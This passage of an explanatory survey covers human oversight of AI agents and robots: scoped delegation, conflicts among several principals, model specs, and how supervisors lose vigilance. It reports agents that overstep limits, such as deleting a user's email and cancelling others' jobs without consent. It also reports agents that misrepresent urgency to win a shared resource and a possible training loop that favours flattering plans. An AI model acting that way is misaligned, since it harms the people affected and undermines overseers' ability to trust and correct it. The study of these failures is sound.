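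No real money or messages were involved, and the simulated day took only a few minutes. The four categories are also very coarse, since "spend money" covers both the taxi the user asked for and insurance she didn't ask for. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. This seems more promising than asking people to write better rules from scratch.

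### Scoped and conditional delegation

Designers can also limit an agent's access so that it closely matches what the user has permitted. Yue's request only required the agent to read her email. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it had lost all her instructions. Once she had seen its suggestions, she could have let it delete only the messages it had suggested deleting.

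Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a way to write and enforce such grants. Apps often get access through OAuth, a standard under which a service issues a digital token that states what an app may do for a user. The token's contents don't change when circumstances do, and the standard copes badly with agents that pass work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li instead have software check the delegation every time an agent acts. For the man who has to reach Lisbon for his sister's wedding, a grant might look like this:

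- **Scope:** the agent may read his calendar for Friday and Saturday and buy one flight to Lisbon.
- **Conditions:** the ticket costs less than €300, he pays with his own card, and the grant expires at six this evening.
- **Passing it on:** a second agent may search for flights but not pay for them.

An action goes ahead only if

(the man himself may do it) ∧ (the grant covers it) ∧ (the conditions hold now)

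Each agent in a chain can pass on only part of what it received, so the scope narrows at every step:

scope of second agent ⊆ scope of first agent ⊆ what the man may do

Agency law has a similar rule. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible for what the subagent does.

**Somebody has to write the grants.** Kanchi doubts that organisations can tailor access to each task, because assignments can change hourly and access rules change slowly. Ibrahim and Li would reduce the work by adding the delegation to an organisation's existing rules. That helps a company that already records who may open which document, but is much less useful to someone at home, who has no such records and, judging by Yan's study, may put off even four simple decisions.

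**Software has to recognise what an action does.** Yan also built a program in which a language model reads each tool's description and decides whether the tool spends, sends, deletes and so on. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Read-only access enforced by the email service avoids this problem.

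**A narrow grant can stop useful work.** The "never" rules in Yan's study blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. If the only flight that lands before the wedding costs €310, the Lisbon agent has to ask the man for permission, and he may be asleep. An expiry time limits the damage from a forgotten grant, but it can also stop a slow task just before it finishes.

**An agent can still do harm within its scope.** Kanchi tested two kinds of enforcement in a setting where two agents handled separate security incidents and competed for one shared slot. Without enforcement, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. With DeepSeek V3.2, these counts were 24 and 14 of 40. A fixed rule that refused any action on another agent's incident ended the interference and the missed deadlines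 without extra model calls. A second language model that checked each action did almost as well, but needed 10 to 30 extra calls per run, at about 0.8 seconds each.

Both methods checked whose incident an action named, but neither could detect whether the action was honest. Agents sometimes exaggerated the urgency of their own incident to take the slot, and in one run this made the other agent miss its deadline. Similarly, an email agent with permission to archive newsletters could archive the one its user was waiting for. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, then a chance to undo the action. This would suit archiving a newsletter much better than permanently deleting it.

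## When users and other people want different things

The "user" of a robot or an AI agent is often several people. A company may own a robot, a family may rent it, an older relative may live with it, and visitors may have to put up with it. At work, an employee gives an AI agent its tasks, but her employer pays for it and may want to know what she asks it. The developer of the underlying model has also decided how it should behave.

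Suppose a care company rents a robot to a man whose 82-year-old mother lives alone. Her doctor has prescribed blood pressure tablets, but she refuses them because they make her dizzy. She understands that this raises her risk of a stroke. Her son and the doctor both want her to take them, and her son tells the robot to crush a tablet into her soup. She tells it to stop mentioning the tablets, say nothing to her son, and leave the packet by her bed, although her three-year-old grandson visits on Sundays.

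If her welfare were the only thing at stake, the robot could tell her about the risk and then do as she decides. But her son pays for the robot, her doctor is responsible for her treatment, and the boy could swallow the tablets.

### Rules for settling the conflict

| Rule | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed order of authority, son first** | Crushes the tablet into her soup | Paying for the robot gives him power over her body |
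| **Fixed order of authority, mother first** | Drops the subject and leaves the packet by her bed, even on Sundays | Nobody in the order speaks for the child |
| **Limits nobody may override** | Refuses to hide the tablet and keeps the packet out of the boy's reach | It still has to decide whether to remind her or tell her son |
| **Weighing everyone's interests** | Whatever scores best in total | Enough worried relatives can outweigh her |
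| **A legitimate public process** | Follows the law on consent and confidentiality | The law is slow to change and leaves gaps |

A fixed order of priority lets anyone work out beforehand whose instruction wins. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another argument for one. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

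The trouble with a single order of priority is that it has to cover every subject. The son should probably have the final say over what the robot buys with his card, but not over what his mother swallows. The care company could give each of them authority over different subjects, but somebody would then have to decide which subject a request belongs to. For example, telling the son about a missed dose concerns both her medicine and the service he pays for.

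Limits protect people who can't give the robot instructions, such as the grandson, but they work poorly in exceptional cases. Doctors and courts sometimes approve hidden medicine for a patient with advanced dementia who can't make the decision herself, and a robot with an absolute ban on giving it couldn't help.

Cantucci and Falcone, in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, want robots to consider other people's interests as well as the user's. They describe each of a robot's plans as

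π = ⟨p, γ, λ, b⟩

where p is what the plan achieves, γ is its preconditions, λ is its constraints and b is the steps. In their example, a museum visitor feels hot and asks a robot for fresh air. The robot checks whether it can open the window, then whether the museum forbids this or other visitors would mind, and finally whether a small child could fall out over the low sill.

The window is an easy case, because a child's life obviously matters more than fresh air. The tablets are harder. Suppose that hiding one is worth +6 for the mother's health, −10 for overriding her decision and +3 for her son's peace of mind, and that accepting her refusal is worth 0. Then

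6 − 10 + 3 = −1

so the robot accepts her refusal. But if her daughter and her brother are just as worried as her son, the total becomes

6 − 10 + (3 × 3) = 5

and the robot hides the tablet. Nothing about the mother has changed, and it seems wrong that she should lose control of her own body because she has a large family. A designer could avoid this by giving her decision a far bigger number, but that would amount to a limit.

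Cantucci and Falcone also expect conflict when a robot acts on goals its user never stated. She may misunderstand what it is doing, doubt that it is acting in her interest, find its behaviour unacceptable, or deny that it should be making such proposals at all. The mother in this example has good reason to doubt that the robot is acting in her interest, since her son is paying. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how common these reactions are.

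None of these rules settles who should write the order, the limits or the numbers. The Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University thinks the public should. *Trust & Safety*, a chapter by Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021), presents the project's position that robot designers face the same moral disagreement as the rest of society, and that democracy is the only workable way anyone has found to accommodate such disagreement without mass oppression. Societies should therefore choose the values in AI systems as they settle other conflicts over values, and adapt their institutions to do it. The project adds that democracies have to respect basic human rights, the rights of cultural groups and indigenous land claims.

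Without that last condition, a majority could vote to let families medicate their parents in secret. So this position includes some limits that nobody may override, and its supporters need to explain who sets them. It is also more a principle than a procedure. No legislature will vote on how often a robot may mention tablets, and a manufacturer that sells in forty countries will face forty different sets of rules on the questions that legislatures do take up.

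In this case, though, public institutions have already settled most of the conflict. Many countries let an adult who can make her own decisions refuse treatment, so the robot shouldn't hide the tablet. A limit can keep the packet away from the child. Within those bounds, the mother can decide about reminders. If her son asks, the robot can tell him that it doesn't discuss her medicine, which keeps her confidence without lying to him. He may reasonably feel that this isn't what he is paying for, so the care company should explain the rule before he signs.

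### What people want from care robots

For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2017), Draper and Sorell held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who looked after someone, and professional carers. They discussed scenarios in which an older person and somebody else disagreed about how to use a robot. Participants favoured persuasion, negotiation and compromise. They tended to agree that the older person's autonomy often comes first, though not in every case. They also considered it relevant whether the user and the robot's provider had made an agreement before the robot entered the home.

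The mother could have used such an agreement to decide whether the robot may report missed doses. But it has the same drawback as the permission rules in Yan's study, because she would be deciding about situations she hadn't faced yet.

Focus groups can reveal what worries people and why, but a survey is better for finding out how many share the worry. The Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) surveyed 4,135 American adults and found that 59% wouldn't want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and 64% expected such robots to make older people feel more isolated. Both studies asked about imagined robots and are almost ten years old, so they are weak evidence about how people would feel after living with a current one. Still, no rule for ranking instructions addresses the worry about isolation. Even if the robot handled the tablets perfectly, the son could visit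 less often because it is there.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank people

A few companies supply the language models behind many agents and some robots, so their rules will settle a lot of these conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026, describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, does the same for its Claude models.

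Both companies broadly put themselves first, then the businesses that build products on their models, then users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. As OpenAI explained before this update, most rules are defaults that developers or users can change. Only a fairly small set of hard rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, binds everyone.

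Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the rewrite left this ranking essentially unchanged. One exception is the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. OpenAI moved it down to a level where a user can explicitly override it. This could matter for people like the grandson, because side effects often fall on people other than the user. The hard rules still protect him from the worst of them.

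Anthropic's order is less strict. Anthropic asks Claude to treat a business's instructions roughly as an employee treats instructions from a fairly trusted employer, and to follow reasonable ones without being given a reason. But businesses can't remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It also shouldn't deceive them in ways that damage their interests. A care company could stop Claude from discussing medicine with the mother, but it couldn't have Claude lie to her about what is in the soup.

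The mother and her son may both be users, so ranking businesses above users doesn't settle a dispute between them. Anthropic allows a business to give different users authority over different matters, so the care company could put the mother in charge of her medicine and her son in charge of spending. Claude should also be considerate towards people who give it no instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests.

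**Unstated wishes.** OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look beyond the literal request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. But an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the payee's bank details have changed. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, by considering what the person is immediately asking for, the goal behind it and the standards they would expect the result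 to meet.

**User welfare.** OpenAI wants its models to point out what a user might regret, such as sending an angry email, and then leave the choice to the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against treating a prediction of what a user will eventually conclude as "a decision the user has already made". So the robot shouldn't give the mother the tablet on the grounds that she would want it if she thought about it properly. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, but to avoid paternalism and respect their right to decide matters within their own lives.

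The companies differ more over when a model should refuse. OpenAI wrote in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A model that follows the Spec shouldn't refuse a permitted request just because it thinks refusing would be better for society. Anthropic also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but beyond these Claude can decline to do something it judges seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks for it. Claude has to refuse openly and mustn't use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Mowshowitz sees a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character, and thinks the rewrite may have widened it.

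Under either approach, the robot would probably refuse to hide medicine in the soup. OpenAI's hard rules cover violations of the law, and secretly medicating a competent adult is illegal in many places. Claude might refuse because of the deception, even where no law forbade it. OpenAI's approach makes it easier for a care company to predict what its robot will do. Anthropic's may handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it depends more on Claude's judgement being good. Neither document is a reliable guide to what a particular robot will do, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

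The two companies also decide these rankings themselves. OpenAI publishes its Spec, collects public feedback and has changed the text in response, but its own staff approve the final version. That is much better than secrecy, though it falls well short of the democratic process that the Humanising Machine Intelligence project has in mind.

### When everyone has their own agent

Another way to avoid ranking people is to give each of them an agent that serves nobody else. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared different arrangements of agents. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and these agents either could or couldn't message each other. The researchers ran most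 scenarios 20 times for each arrangement, with up to five language models.

The settings were:

- **Computing budget:** agents for 4 to 16 researchers share a budget too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** agents for four programmers each try to get a correction into shared software before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic:** agents for urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, so they have to move routine patients and rebook them.
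- **Group orders:** agents for 4 to 16 people arrange a shared meal, reservation or trip, and one person has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

These are the results for two of the models when the separate agents could exchange messages:

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
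| **Computing budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Merge queue** | Value of merged corrections, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the person's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

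Too much loyalty to their own users doesn't explain most of this. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams failed some urgent patients whose details had arrived over several calls. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In the group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before that agent ordered only 47–67% of the time.

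Some agents also treated people other than their own users badly. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better group total can come at the expense of someone whose job another agent cancelled. In the group orders, agents made at least one edit that went against the person's request in 65–77% of runs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of these runs. Claude models judged both consent and unsupported claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check those judgements against human ones.

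The result is strong evidence that serving each user faithfully isn't enough to produce a good outcome for the group, but it doesn't show that everyone should share one agent. The coordinator had an advantage because it received every request directly, and the researchers chose scenarios where sensible compromises existed. A mother and son who disagree about medicine may have no such compromise. The researchers also defined the measure of success in each setting, such as the value of the finished jobs. People who share a budget often disagree about how to measure success, and a coordinator would need some rule for ranking their claims.

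Separate agents did much better once they had a procedure to follow. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's, when its instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value put the Claude teams ahead of the coordinator when there were 4 or 8 users, but not when there were 16.

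The same remedy didn't work everywhere. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, 45.5% succeeded with no changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised that to just 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. That check is part of the ordering service, so designing each agent around its own user wouldn't have produced it. Whoever runs a shared calendar, budget or shopping cart has to build in such checks, and people whose agents meet where nobody is in charge may have to do without them.

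## Letting people see what the machine will do and stop it

When Summer Yue's agent began deleting her email, she could see what it was doing, knew it was wrong, and had a few minutes to act, but she couldn't use her phone to stop it. To correct a machine in time, a person must see what it is about to do, understand what that means, and have enough time and a control that works. Even if a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, someone still has to notice when to do so.

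### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who devised the ten-level scale of automation with Verplank, studied people who direct machines from a distance, such as robots in space. He calls this supervisory control, by analogy with a person who directs a human subordinate. The supervisor sends goals, constraints and plans. The machine sends back reports of progress and difficulties, and raw sensor data if she asks for it. Sheridan divides her work into five functions:

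1. **Plan.** The table's owner decides that it has to be ready by seven and that her drink stays.
2. **Teach.** She turns the plan into instructions the robot can carry out.
3. **Monitor.** She watches for signs that it is going wrong.
4. **Intervene.** She changes the instructions or takes over.
5. **Learn.** She remembers that the robot misjudges half-full glasses, and plans for that next time.

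A version of the list from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, adds diagnosing the problem before intervening.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this describes people who supervise coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. Planning and teaching had largely merged, because a plan in ordinary language also serves as the instruction. Many developers stopped watching while the agent worked. One planned the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. These developers checked the work once the agent had finished, then told the agent what to change or fixed the work themselves.

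In a sample of 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found 366 passages about reviewing finished work and only 73 about monitoring. They had chosen threads that discussed supervision at length, so the counts don't measure how developers spend their time, but they are consistent with what the 19 developers did. Reviewing afterwards suits code because a developer can usually restore the old version, but it works much less well for actions that can't be undone, such as pouring away a drink.

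Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why monitoring is the hardest function to keep up. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she checks each reply before it goes out, she might as well not have delegated the work. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a breach of confidence after the damage is done. They would therefore have her put much of her effort into setting limits before the agent acts.

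Reviewing only the results also misses some problems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users also have to check how it worked. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that because agents act quickly across many systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone reviews it.

### Motion that shows where a robot is heading

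A robot can give its owner more time to stop it by making its goal obvious early. Suppose an empty glass stands near her half-finished drink and the robot reaches for one of them. If she can't tell which one until the gripper closes, she can't stop it in time to keep her drink.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal, usually the most efficient path. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. They compare the difference to handwriting, which people make clearer in a letter than in a diary.

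To plan legible motion, the robot models what the observer will infer. This is the kind of inference that assistive robots make about people, with the roles reversed. For a movement that started at S and has reached Q, the probability that she gives to a goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand. C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The square brackets therefore contain the extra cost of going to G this way instead of directly. The more wasteful a path would be for a goal, the less likely she thinks that goal is.

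In this example, cost is simply distance, each glass is 8 units from the start, and the robot's hand has moved 3 units towards the empty one. It can go straight or bend slightly away from the drink:

| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortest way on to the empty glass** | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| **Shortest way on to the drink** | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| **Extra distance if it wants the empty glass** | 0.0 | 0.2 |
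| **Extra distance if it wants the drink** | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| **Probability she gives to the empty glass** | 88% | 94% |

The bend costs the robot very little and halves her doubt. A planner scores the whole movement with

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where G* is the true goal and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments, for example T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds. In words, legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, counting the start most. A planner for predictable motion just minimises C.

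Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with 18 people who filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one to gather the right ingredients. When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 liked legible motion best. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

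Legible motion didn't significantly shorten the whole task, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check that they had guessed its goal correctly. But for someone who may need to stop the robot, recognising its goal quickly matters more than finishing the task quickly. The study didn't test whether people stopped a robot that was reaching for the wrong thing.

Robots can also exaggerate their movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people shown a very roundabout path became less confident and more inclined to think that the robot was doing something else. They therefore limit how roundabout the path can be. Choosing a measure for this is difficult, because people disagree about what a robot will do. Five people asked how a two-armed robot would reach for a bottle gave five different answers.

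### Choosing what to communicate

People sometimes need to know a robot's next move more than its final goal. In a corridor, a person mainly wants to know which side the robot will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk towards a robot in a hallway. People moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination.

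A second study, also with 45 people, found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. Goyal and colleagues model distraction by dividing the costs by a number λ, which is larger for someone paying less attention. With a λ of 4 in the example of the two glasses, the owner would give the empty glass a probability of only 62% on the straight path and 66% on the bent one. In this model, a distracted owner can infer very little from motion alone, so the robot should probably speak before it takes anything she might miss.

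A robot that helps someone steer has no goal apart from the user's. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that the robot move in a way that shows what it believes that goal is, and show its confidence by how much control it takes.

Software agents have no arm to watch, so they have to describe their plans. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, suggest that designers make three choices:

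- **What to communicate:** the agent's current state, its reasons, or what it will do next.
- **At what level:** the immediate action, the next few steps, or the overall goal.
- **Through which channel:** for example, text, sound or vibration.

They recommend more detail while an agent is planning or the task is unfamiliar, and short signals when time is limited. The framework is sensible, but they illustrate it with scenarios and don't test it. For Yue's inbox, it suggests a message like "I will delete these 200 emails next" instead of a running list of emails already deleted.

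Sheridan suggested something similar for robots in space. The operator would try commands on a simulated robot and send them to the real one only when satisfied with the result. A preview like this lets a person take as much time as she wants, but it works only if the simulation matches what the machine will do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show what can happen when people are supposed to stop an automatic system but lack some of what they need to do so. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. After the pilots countered MCAS, it could push the nose down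 again five seconds later.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found in its final report on the Lion Air crash that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control. Their manual didn't mention MCAS. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have appeared, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupts automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS.

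The crew had a pair of working switches that could cut power to the motor that moves the tail. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. In Sheridan's terms, intervention worked on that flight but learning failed. The earlier crew's report left out important symptoms and didn't mention the switches, so the next crew couldn't learn from what had happened.

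Pilots could also need more time to respond than Boeing assumed. The US House Transportation Committee (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's tests of an MCAS failure had left out the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Boeing had therefore considered a failure and relied on the pilots to deal with it, so Shneiderman's account, in which the designers believed that MCAS could not fail, is too simple.

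The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had sent airlines instructions after the first crash. They used the switches, but then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, and at that speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators (2022) blamed MCAS. The US board agreed that it was a cause, but objected that the investigators had written too little in their report about how the crew managed the engines and the tail.

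These crashes are strong evidence that a stop control isn't enough if people can't diagnose the problem or use the control under real conditions. Better information alone might not have saved the aircraft, since the Ethiopian crew had more of it and still crashed. The crashes also don't show that automation generally makes flying more dangerous. MCAS followed a fixed rule and didn't infer anyone's intention, so the case provides no estimate of how often people will fail to correct an AI agent.

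Before letting the aircraft fly again, the US aviation regulator required MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle became too steep, and never push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column. These changes leave pilots with less to notice and do in an emergency, which is probably more reliable than only giving them more information.

### Why it is hard to supervise a reliable machine

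The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to handle whatever they couldn't automate. They install a machine because it makes decisions better or faster than an operator does, yet they ask her to check it. Her skills fade because she rarely does the task herself, but she has to take over when something unusual happens and she needs more skill than normal.

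The most reliable machines may require the most training for their users. If a home robot clears the table correctly on 300 evenings, its owner has no reason to watch it on the 301st and may not stop it when it takes the wrong glass.

Bainbridge drew on research by Norman Mackworth (1948), who had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. This laboratory task was very dull, and someone supervising an agent has more to look at, but the next study found the same difficulty in ordinary work.

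**Over-trust.** For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. The random assignment makes this experiment unusually good evidence for Bainbridge's argument, although the recruiters were judging recommendations and couldn't watch a machine act. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* revisits the experiment and applies it to AI agents.

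Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to take back control from an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet.

The average takeover time can be a poor guide to how much time a designer should allow. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have covered about 800 metres in that time. Many of these drivers could have reacted faster in an emergency. But real takeovers could also take longer than studies suggest, because most studies use simulators in which people expect something to happen,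 and drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the road.

Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 5 of every 100 requests were bad, someone who read them all carefully would approve 95%, and someone who read none of them could approve 100%. To tell these users apart, you have to know which requests deserved a refusal. Yan's experiment specified this, and people still approved much of the overreach.

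In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be better supervision rather than carelessness, but the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

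### Do agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue as follows:

1. A user has to pursue her own goal while also checking the agent's plans, tools and actions.
2. The agent produces this material faster than she can read it, and keeps asking for approval, so she starts to approve without looking closely.
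3. Because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the skill to judge it, or never acquires it.
4. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success, training can favour agents whose plans sound confident and are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely.

They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and conclude that developers should take the mental demands on supervisors as seriously as an agent's abilities.

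The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. The developers in Park and colleagues' study often looked away while the agent worked, and Yan's participants approved many actions they should have questioned. The evidence on skills is more mixed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights growths during the examination. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

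In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This supports the claim that people may never acquire the skill to check an agent's work, but the study measured learning over a single session, not the loss of an established skill.

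Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence of lower connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. This is much weaker support, because lower connectivity during one task doesn't show that anybody has become worse at judging an agent. All three studies concern people who used AI to help with a task, and they don't separate the effects of supervising an agent from the effects of doing less of the work. If people get worse because they do less of the work, a supervisor who regularly does the task herself might not get worse at all.

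Mitchell and colleagues plausibly warn that the training loop in the fourth step could occur. They point out that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which would make approval a misleading signal. But they don't show that an agent has learned to exploit its supervisor's tiredness.

They group their remedies into six kinds:

| Remedy | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate friction** | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's | People may dislike it and turn it off |
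| **Better-designed decisions** | The agent asks only about important actions, or presents related ones together | Someone has to decide what is important |
| **Monitoring the supervisor** | Software plants known errors to see if she catches them | An employer could use the results against her |
| **Training** | She regularly does the task without AI | It uses up some of the time the agent saved |
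| **Workload limits** | Breaks, and shifts shared among several people | It needs several qualified people |
| **Role design** | The supervisor doesn't profit from approving | At home, the user and the supervisor are the same person |

Planted errors would help with the problem of the 93%, since they show whether a person notices requests she ought to refuse. But they cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues draw most of these ideas from research on other kinds of systems, and they don't test the full set on people who supervise agents. It isn't clear, for example, whether stopping an agent to ask its user "what evidence would change your mind?" would still make the user think the hundredth time.

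They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but people are already adapting to some extent. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, and developers in the Reddit communities Park and colleagues studied said they still write the difficult parts themselves so that they understand the system.

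Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records can help, but these may not solve the problem. A person too tired to read a plan probably won't read an explanation of it. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can also make people too trusting.

The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's approval can't produce them if those people have stopped checking. The objection is partly right, because more reliable agents would leave a supervisor fewer errors to catch. But by Bainbridge's argument, they would also make the supervisor less prepared for the errors that remain.

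Many of these remedies suit a company better than a household, since the table's owner has no colleague to relieve her. She could still have the robot show her a list of everything it plans to throw away before it starts, and ask her separately about anything she couldn't get back. She is more likely to keep checking one list each evening than to keep watching the robot clear every plate.

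## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons. The word "meaningful" matters because somebody switches on nearly every weapon, but that alone may give them very little control.

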